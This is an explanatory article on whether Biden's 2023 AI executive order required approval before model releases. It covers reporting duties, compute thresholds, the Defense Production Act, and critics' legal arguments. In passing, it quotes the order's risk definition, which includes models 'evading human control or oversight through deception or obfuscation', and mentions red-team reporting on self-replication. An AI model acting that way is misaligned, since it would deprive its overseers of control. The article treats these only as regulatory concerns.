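# Did Biden's 2023 AI order require government approval before AI models were released?

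## What did the order require of AI developers?

Under Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the Commerce Department was to collect reports from developers of very large AI models on their training runs, security and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Contrary to a common claim, the order did not require developers to get a licence or any other government approval before releasing a model. The order was the Biden administration's broadest action on AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from visas to hiring discrimination.

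An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It is not a statute, and it has the force of law only where the president's authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to require the reports in Section 4.2. A later president can revoke an order, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025.

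Most of Biden's order was addressed to officials, as is usual for executive orders. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the weeks after the signing, describes as noteworthy that the order also placed obligations on private companies. Formally, the Secretary of Commerce was to impose those obligations within 90 days, by 28 January 2024.

### Reporting, licensing and pre-approval

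A reporting requirement is a duty to give the government information. For example, a traveller who enters the United States with more than $10,000 in cash must declare it to customs but doesn't need permission to bring it in.

Under a licensing regime, an activity such as driving a car is illegal until an authority grants permission, which it may refuse or later withdraw. Pre-approval, also called preclearance, is required for each product before its release. For example, a drug company may have every permit it needs to run its factory, but it still cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves that medicine.

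US administrative law draws much the same line between approval and reporting. In the National Archives' text, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines a "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". "Licensing" includes the process by which an agency grants, denies, suspends or revokes a license. These definitions cover pre-approval but do not appear to cover a duty to report. The phrase "or other form of permission" suggests that everything on the list, including registration, is a kind of permission, and a company that files a report under Section 4.2 does not receive permission by filing it.

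### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applies its reporting requirement for models to "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A company could therefore owe a report before it had trained anything. The order does not define what counts as demonstrating an intent.

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. To meet the definition, a model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a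 serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

Three examples of such risks follow in the definition:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
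- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with dangerous capabilities met the order's definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

Section 4.2(a)(i) then lists what the companies had to report. Clause (A) covers any ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, and the physical and cyber defences that protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". Clause (B) covers the finished weights, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. The company had to report who owned and possessed the weights and what it did to protect them.

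Clause (C) concerns red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find harmful capabilities or flaws in an AI system. Companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. They also had to describe their steps to meet safety objectives, such as reducing a danger that the tests had exposed. Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to report their own test results on four subjects: help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons; the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them; the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and a model's potential to replicate or spread itself.

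Clause (C) did not clearly require companies to test their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) that both the American and European rules rest on the notion that systems above a certain size need to go through intensive testing. The order's interim wording is weaker, covering the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to hand over. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance seems to presuppose that companies would test their models, but it does not separately require them to.

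The duty to report computing clusters, in Section 4.2(a)(ii), applied more widely. It covered companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, which could include a university or a private investor. They had to report the acquisition, the cluster's existence and location, and its total available computing power. The duty applied regardless of what the owner used the machines for.

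Companies had to supply information about their models "on an ongoing basis", starting with their plans, which fits poorly with a single approval at the point of release. Neither "release" nor "deployment" appears in Section 4.2(a) or (b). Those subsections set no waiting period after a report and no pass mark for models. A developer whose model did badly in a red-team test had to report the result and describe its mitigations, but the text attaches no further consequence to the result. The Secretary of Commerce could define which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered, but the subsections contain no procedure for approving or rejecting a model.

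Other parts of the order come closer to requiring a licence, but they concern future policy. Section 4.4 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to send the president recommendations "for regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might do so. Section 4.6 called for a public consultation, followed by recommendations, on models whose weights anyone can download. Section 8(b)(ii) mentions "pre-market assessment" of AI tools for health care, but it called for a strategy that would include the infrastructure for such assessments. None of these passages required the developer of a general-purpose model to obtain permission.

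### The thresholds

Section 3(k) would have been hard to apply by itself, since a company cannot know before training whether its model will turn out to be good at, say, finding software flaws. Section 4.2(b) therefore had the Secretary of Commerce define technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to the duty, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three interim thresholds applied:

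- for models in general, training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) of more than 10^26 operations;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, a limit one thousand times lower;
- for computing clusters, machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

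The thresholds do not perfectly match the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order required reports on dual-use foundation models, but its interim test for a model mentioned only the amount of computation and the kind of data. Morrison Foerster suggested that the likely explanation was that any model above a threshold necessarily counted as dual-use. That reading is sensible for the general threshold but harder to apply to the biological one, because a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences may not have learned from "broad data" or be useful across a wide range of contexts.

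Harris and Jaikaran cited researchers' estimates that no model by 2023 had been trained with as many operations as the general threshold of 10^26, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just under it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had taken 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. Morrison Foerster relayed a press report in which a Biden official said the administration had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably catch the next generation. The firm also relayed a White House spokesperson's statement that the mandate would apply to "all future commercial AI models in the US", which was far broader than anything in the order's text.

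A developer can estimate in advance which side of the line a model will fall. For a standard large language model the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the same formula as an approximation for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The Commission lets developers choose any method of estimation.

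Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it under the interim rule. Doubling the parameters to two trillion with the same data would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^26, and the developer would have had to report. The one-trillion-parameter model would also exceed the threshold if it were trained on more than about 16.7 trillion tokens.

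A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, and at 40% of that speed the work would take about 29 days. The duty to report clusters therefore applied to anyone who owned enough hardware to train a reportable model in about a month.

How many chips that meant depends on the speed assumed for each chip. Morrison Foerster estimated around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the leading AI chip of the time, using a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The European Commission uses 989 trillion for the same chip, which gives about 100,000 chips. The higher speed assumes a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, and Clark noted that this shortcut is generally not relevant to training. Lower-precision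 arithmetic can also double a chip's speed, and the order did not specify a precision.

Clark also estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, assuming H100 chips at 40% efficiency, low-precision arithmetic and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Adding 50% for bugs and failed attempts raised the estimate to $104 million. Probably very few American companies had spent that much on a single training run by March 2024, when Clark published the estimate, so the reporting requirement at first affected only a handful of firms.

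The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of what it can do, and it has become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* attributes this to the growing role of methods beyond the initial training on large amounts of text, such as training on data generated by other models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The order's interim threshold would have missed these models had it still applied. That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to catch the most capable systems, but it has no bearing on whether models above the threshold needed approval. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a modest case for such thresholds, recommending that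 regulators use them to identify models for notification and closer scrutiny and update them as the technology changes.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

Section 4.2(c) and (d) cover companies that rent out computing power over the internet, and descriptions of the order sometimes confuse these rules with those for AI developers. The Secretary of Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. In the interim, the test for such a model also included 10^26 operations, but it required training on a cluster above the size threshold as well. Under further proposed rules, providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities and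 kept records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden therefore sent the order to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as a further step in an emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015. This part of Section 4.2 does contain an outright prohibition. American providers would have to bar a foreign reseller from selling their computing power abroad unless it agreed to report foreign training runs. The reseller could satisfy that condition by filing the reports, and the prohibition did not apply to an American developer releasing its own model.

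## Could the government have used the order to stop a release?

The order gave officials no lawful way to stop a developer from releasing a model. The reporting requirements in Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department used the Act's power to collect information. A company risked prosecution for refusing to report, whether or not it released a model.

### The penalty for not reporting

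Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president, or an official with delegated authority, may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that these powers extend to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Critics disputed whether they covered safety tests of AI models.

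The section also limits the government. An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before starting it, and the government must make sure no federal agency already holds adequate data. Officials may not publish what a company has supplied in confidence unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with Section 705, or with a rule or order under it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who wilfully leaks confidential answers faces the same penalty. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. The fine is tiny compared with the $69 million that Clark estimated for a training run at the order's threshold, so executives would probably have worried more about prison.

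A developer that filed every report, disclosed that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, and released the model the next day would have committed no offence under Section 705. A developer that ignored the reporting duty could have been prosecuted even if it never released its model.

The government might have tried to stop a release under Section 706, which lets the president ask a court to halt a violation of the Act or enforce compliance. But the violation would have been a company's failure to report, and the natural remedy is an order to file the report. Section 705 also penalizes acts prohibited by a rule issued under that section, so in theory Commerce could have written a rule against releasing a model before reporting on it. Commerce would have had to defend that rule as a means of gathering information, and it never proposed one.

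### The survey of January 2024

Commerce made its first demands through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarised her as saying that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a great deal of computing power, and about their safety testing. Raimondo said that the department would review the safety data, but not that it would approve the models.

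The White House publicised the survey on 29 January, the day its AI Council met to review the order's first three months. That day's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (White House, 2024), states that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, especially safety-test results. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes this statement.

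Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, described the order in terms closer to pre-approval. He said in an interview that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that "companies need to meet that bar". Carrier Management (2024) quoted him in a report on the new disclosure rule. Buchanan was discussing a duty to disclose test results, and the order set no bar for a model to meet, though a reader could easily take his remark to mean that officials would check each model and hold back the unsafe ones.

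Commerce had already collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September 2024, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note published that month by the law firm WSGR. The note does not name the companies, and Commerce does not appear to have published a list, so it is unclear which companies replied or how fully.

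### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, therefore proposed a permanent reporting system on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The full text followed two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), with a month for public comment.

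Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau each quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months: training a model above the threshold, or acquiring a cluster above the threshold. A notice due on 15 April would thus cover plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, and three time limits applied to the replies:

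- 30 days to answer the questions;
- 14 days to resubmit a notice or an answer that the Bureau found incomplete;
- seven days to answer any request for clarification, with the option of asking for more time.

A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

The Bureau kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations for models but left those trained on biological data to a separate survey. For clusters, it kept the capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also excluded the extra speed that chips gain by skipping zeros in calculations. This supports the higher of the two estimates of how many H100 chips would reach the threshold, about 100,000, although the Bureau still did not specify the precision of the arithmetic.

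The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The estimate seems low for companies that would have to describe their security and testing in detail, but even several times as much would be a small burden for firms of that size.

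The proposal went further than the order in one respect. The Bureau listed four topics as requirements of Section 4.2(a)(i), but the order contains only three. The fourth was "other information" on the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns. Under the proposal, the Bureau's questions "may not be limited to" these topics. A company therefore could not have known in advance everything it would have to disclose, which is a fair reason to complain about the rule's burden and reach.

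The proposed rule contained no approval step. A company could start a training run, finish it and release the model while the Bureau's questions were still outstanding, as long as it answered them on time. The Bureau wanted the answers mainly to judge whether the defence industry could rely on American models and whether the government should invest in or support their development. It also mentioned countering dangerous capabilities and ensuring adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. Those aims might have led to further intervention, but the rule gave the Bureau no new power to intervene.

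Commerce had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order, and it does not appear to have done so since.

### Testing before release

The government did get access to some models before the public did, under separate, voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding. The agreements allowed the institute to receive major new models before and after their release, test them for dangerous capabilities and suggest improvements. The institute and its British counterpart later tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings after each model's release.

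These agreements look more like licensing than anything in Section 4.2 does, because government scientists examined a particular model before its launch. But neither company needed the institute's consent to release its model, and other developers released models without such an agreement.

A voluntary scheme can still become de facto licensing, in which developers need no formal licence but in practice cannot release a model without official consent. That would require some pressure on companies to wait, such as the threat of losing government contracts. There is no public sign of such pressure under Biden's order, or of officials delaying or blocking a release. Voluntary testing also continued after the order ended. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports new agreements with the institute's successor in May 2026.

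### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of Biden's orders. Commerce no longer had an instruction to demand reports from AI developers, and the proposed rule lost its main basis. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

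The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. Commerce's authority to run industry surveys came from Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which stayed in force, so another president could ask for a similar survey without new legislation. The revocation also did not erase earlier breaches, because Section 706 of the Act allows offences committed under an order to be prosecuted after the order ends. No prosecution over the AI survey is publicly known.

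A different Biden policy, the AI Diffusion Framework, did require licences, and it used the same computing threshold as the AI order. Commerce issued the framework under export-control law, not the AI order, a week before Biden left office. It defined "controlled models" by a threshold of 10^26 operations, as Kumar and Manning (2025) noted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. A company would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of such a model if it had not made them public, but not to release the model in the United States. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework.

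### Which models crossed the threshold?

By available estimates, no model released before 20 January 2025 took more than 10^26 operations to train. Kumar and Manning, using Epoch AI's database, put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The largest they list for 2024 is OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. These figures are outside estimates because companies seldom publish their own, and the 2024 data were probably incomplete. But they are consistent with the Bureau's assessment in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

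As of April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above the threshold. These were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, weeks after the revocation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, was below the threshold. Anthropic said it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025).

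The general reporting duty may therefore never have applied to a model that the public could already use. But it did cover planned and ongoing work. A company that released a model above the threshold in February 2025 had almost certainly begun training it while the order was in force, and would have had to report that work to the government.

At least one developer exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. In June 2024 the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the threshold of 10^23. The company put a small version online for anyone to download and offered larger ones through a hosted service, and the order required no approval for either.

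Going by Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below the order's general threshold even if the order had survived. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links this to rapid algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more capability from the same computation. Anthropic clarified that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The proposed rule would have counted such later training too. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for some of the strongest models to have exceeded 10^26.

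### The provisions closest to approval

Several passages of the order outside Section 4.2 concern checks on AI before it is used. The broadest, a policy statement in Section 2(a), calls for mechanisms to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". It guided federal agencies in carrying out the order and placed no duty on developers.

Section 4.3 came closer to binding regulation. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's AI risk management framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Within 240 days of that, White House officials were to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", by regulation or otherwise. Such mandates could have restricted how a power company used AI, but they would have needed separate legal authority and were aimed at infrastructure owners and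 operators, not at developers seeking to release a general-purpose model.

The phrase in the order that most suggests approval is "pre-market assessment" in Section 8(b), but the health-care strategy that section called for created no new approval requirement for AI tools. Many AI medical devices did need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, but older medical-device legislation already required it.

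The order's strictest controls on deployment applied to the government itself. Section 10.1 called for minimum safeguards when federal agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety. In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to stop using non-compliant systems by 1 December unless they obtained an extension or waiver. Those rules could require an agency to stop using a product, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

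## How did critics and supporters describe the reporting rules?

Most of the order's prominent critics understood that Section 4.2 required reports. They argued that Biden lacked the authority to demand them, that stricter rules would follow, or that reporting itself would be a burden. In the days after the signing, some people on social media claimed that the order limited or banned AI models.

### Did Biden have the authority?

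Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, testified against the order before a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. His written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), described Section 4.2 as making companies hand over "highly sensitive business and technical information", including training plans, security measures, ownership of models, red-team results and mitigations. He was describing reporting and testing, not a licence, and his description was close to the order's text.

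Chilson gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act could not support these duties:

- The Act exists to spur defence production in emergencies, mainly by moving government contracts to the front of the queue or paying for new capacity. Officials mostly use Section 705, the power to collect information, to find out where such money is needed. Biden's order would produce no more AI, and its duties would continue indefinitely.
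- The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it at the time.
- There was no emergency. AI had developed over decades, the United States led the field, and many of the harms named in the order, such as fraud and discrimination, were ordinary matters for legislation.

The claim about emergencies is weak, because Congress's findings at the start of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) refer to preparing for military conflicts, disasters and terrorism as well as responding to them. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) quotes another passage, on meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". She still thought Biden had exceeded the Act.

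The constitutional argument depends on whether the Act let the president demand these reports. If it did, Biden was using a power Congress had already given him, and bills that had not passed could not take it away.

The remaining dispute was over the purpose of the reports, on which Mehra made the fullest case against the order. In her paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, she conceded that Section 705's broad wording would give a president significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But she argued that a president may use this discretion only to carry out the Act, which is about supplying the national defence. Past presidents had used the Act for tangible needs such as the Trans-Alaska pipeline and coronavirus vaccines, and AI was not in short supply. She cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus"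 between a president's order and the purpose of the statute behind it. She also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read powers of great economic or political significance into vague statutes.

Mehra took Biden's purposes largely from the order's opening sections, which cover topics such as discrimination and the labelling of AI content. Section 4.2 is much closer to defence, since its interim list of testing topics includes biological weapons and software exploits. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models also lists almost the same risks as the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. A court could well have found the link to defence there. Mehra herself thought courts would probably let a president make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her legal objection was therefore mainly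 to Biden's reasons for demanding information, and less to compulsory disclosure itself.

Twenty Republican state attorneys general had made a similar argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo on 2 February 2024. According to the office of the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence, but not supervise the development of a new technology. They objected to a "gatekeeping function" for the federal government. Fox News quoted them calling the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressuring those developers.

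The attorneys general said the "gatekeeping" would work through mandatory testing and reporting, though the word suggests that Commerce could keep a model off the market. They overstated the testing, which the order did not clearly require. The charge of pretext was about the administration's motives and what it might do later, particularly whether it would press companies to censor chatbots in the name of fighting disinformation.

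The administration argued that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, offered a political defence rather than a legal one at the March hearing, saying that Biden had to act because Congress was doing nothing (The Washington Times, 2024).

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from a research institute on law and AI, offers a better legal defence. It calls two arguments "legally dubious": that the Act is only about production, and that AI is not a national emergency. Commerce had long used Section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

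Even so, LawAI found Biden's use of the Act aggressive by historical standards. President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using Section 705 for industrial surveys in peacetime, and earlier surveys had collected information at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted it indefinitely. This is probably the strongest part of the critics' legal case, because a single survey of AI developers would have resembled Commerce's earlier ones, but the quarterly notices it proposed in September 2024 had little precedent. Commerce did at least tie that proposal to the needs of the defence industry, which Chilson had criticised the order for not mentioning.

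Nobody appears to have tested these arguments in court before Trump revoked the order, although Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Playground AI, offered at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit within days of the signing.

Lawyers who accepted the reporting duty did not think it made licensing by executive order possible. LawAI concluded that a comprehensive licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. It did describe a partial route through Title I of the Act, which covers government priority over contracts and the allocation of materials. In theory, officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licence conditions. LawAI considered this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thought it unlikely, and Biden's order did not attempt it.

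Chilson had also predicted that the order would create "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy". His prediction gained some support in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of the Act to gather information. But he thought Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all. The Pentagon wanted to force a company to supply a model, which is almost the opposite of making it hold one back for approval.

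### Would stricter rules follow?

Many critics worried more about later rules than about the reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that agencies might gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime for AI". His warning was mostly about the order's many requests for guidance, since the reports under Section 4.2 were compulsory from the start. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023) collects Thierer's warning and many other early responses.

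Chilson explained that voluntary guidance could acquire legal force. The Federal Trade Commission often cites established best practices when it accuses a company of treating consumers unfairly, and judges in negligence cases could adopt NIST's testing standards as the level of care they expect from developers. A company that skipped the tests would risk losing a lawsuit. That risk would put real pressure on developers, but liability would follow only after something had gone wrong, and no official would have to approve a model before its release.

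Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, conceded that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but thought it was a step in that direction. He expected the reporting requirements to become more burdensome and small companies to cross the computing threshold as hardware improved, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". His concern about small companies is sound if the threshold never moves, but it would take years to come true. If the price of computation halved every two years, Clark's estimate of $69 million for a training run at the threshold would fall to about $1 million after 12 years. Commerce was to update the threshold regularly and could have raised it in the meantime.

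Ng wanted the government to regulate applications of AI, such as medical software, instead of the underlying models. Mowshowitz, a writer who fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied that regulating applications fails when anyone can download a powerful model, because someone will modify it for every use it makes possible. He said that policing applications would also mean checking the commands people give to AI systems, which would be far more intrusive than watching a few large computing clusters. He thought the threshold might need to come down as training methods improved. They disagreed mainly about how dangerous a model is before anyone uses it, and hardly at all about what the order required.

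Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mixed claims about the order's text with predictions. In *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (Sinofsky, 2023), he compared the order to an imaginary 1970s rule that capped the speed of microprocessors, and he treated its computing thresholds as limits on what people could build. He misread the text, because a speed cap would have stopped anyone from selling a faster chip, while the order only required companies to report the largest models.

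Sinofsky also called the order a clear case of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He guessed that the thresholds came from the companies that had testified before Congress, though he admitted that he had "no idea". He predicted that only the largest firms could cope with the 29 senior officials whom the order involved in AI policy. That could have happened if agencies had followed the order with many binding rules, but it doesn't describe Section 4.2(a) well, because the section's general threshold spared small developers and placed the reporting burden on the largest companies.

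Cruder versions of the same mistake circulated online. One post that Mowshowitz collected described the order as a limit on how much mathematics Americans were allowed to do. Another, by the software developer Jeff Garzik, said that favoured corporations would have no limits while everyone else had to use lesser models, though the wording leaves it unclear whether this was a prediction or an allegation.

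After reading the whole order, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Executive Order* (2023) that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from government officials. If you develop a model above the threshold, he wrote, you must report the training run and its safety precautions "but can do what you want". This accurately describes the order's text.

Mowshowitz called the order a prelude to potential government action, and his list of possible future requirements includes safety measures for training and deploying very large models. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus.AI, complained that an agency would develop tests that models "have to pass". The order contained no pass mark, but Mowshowitz did not point this out. He replied that any reasonable regulatory regime would require models to pass some tests, and that if no open model above a certain level could pass, there should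 be no open models above that level. He also responded to the complaint that large models were now guilty until proven innocent, saying this was untrue of the order but roughly what he hoped the law would become.

The critics were right that some supporters of the reporting rules wanted to go on to something like pre-approval. Mowshowitz accepted that slippery-slope arguments are usually valid, but objected that these critics would make the same argument against any rule. A reader of his post suggested that the order could also lead to further regulation because it brought terms such as "model weights" and computing thresholds into official use, and lawmakers find it easier to regulate things that the government has already defined. This is plausible, but the same definitions could equally be used in a research programme or a rule that exempts small models.

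Because Trump revoked Biden's order, nobody can know what its reporting rules would have become under another administration. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing AI models for cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes it as a voluntary framework that companies would face immense pressure to follow. That pressure could lead to de facto licensing, but it is hard to trace it to Biden's reporting rules, since Trump had already revoked the order that contained them.

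### Would reporting be a burden?

The complaint about confidential data fairly described the text. Companies would have had to tell the government about their training plans, security and models' weaknesses, even if they did no business with it. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Department email accounts the year before, according to The Washington Times. The criminal penalty for officials who leak companies' confidential answers would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

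The attorneys general also complained of a "governmental black box", because the administration had not explained how it would use the information. The complaint had merit, since LawAI noted nearly six months after Commerce sent its survey that no further details of the requirements were public.

James Broughel, a columnist for Forbes, feared that having to report safety results would discourage companies from testing. The order's interim wording did create that incentive, because it covered only tests that a company had run. Mowshowitz shared the worry but thought developers also had a reason to test, because reporting no tests would make them look careless. It is unclear which effect was stronger, but the overall effect was probably small, because the developers most likely to cross the threshold were already testing their models for their own reasons.

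Mehra predicted significant compliance costs and possible delays to new products, which she thought would help China, but she gave no figure for the costs. Commerce estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, far less than the cost of one large training run. Delays were possible because a cautious company might have chosen to hold back a launch until its lawyers finished the paperwork.

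Some critics thought the order threatened open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One claimed that it was "essentially banning" fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters, because developers had to report how they protected their weights. That critic misread the order, which only required developers to describe whatever protection they had. Mowshowitz joked that a developer could comply by emailing officials that it had protected the weights by posting them on a file-sharing network.

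Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licensing, which makes their assessment of the order especially useful here. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments could enforce licences only through "increasingly draconian global surveillance". With Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, they reviewed the order for policies that might harm openness. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the three reported that it contained no licensing requirements and no new liability for developers, and judged it good news on balance for people who favour openness. Every open model released by then was far below the general reporting threshold.

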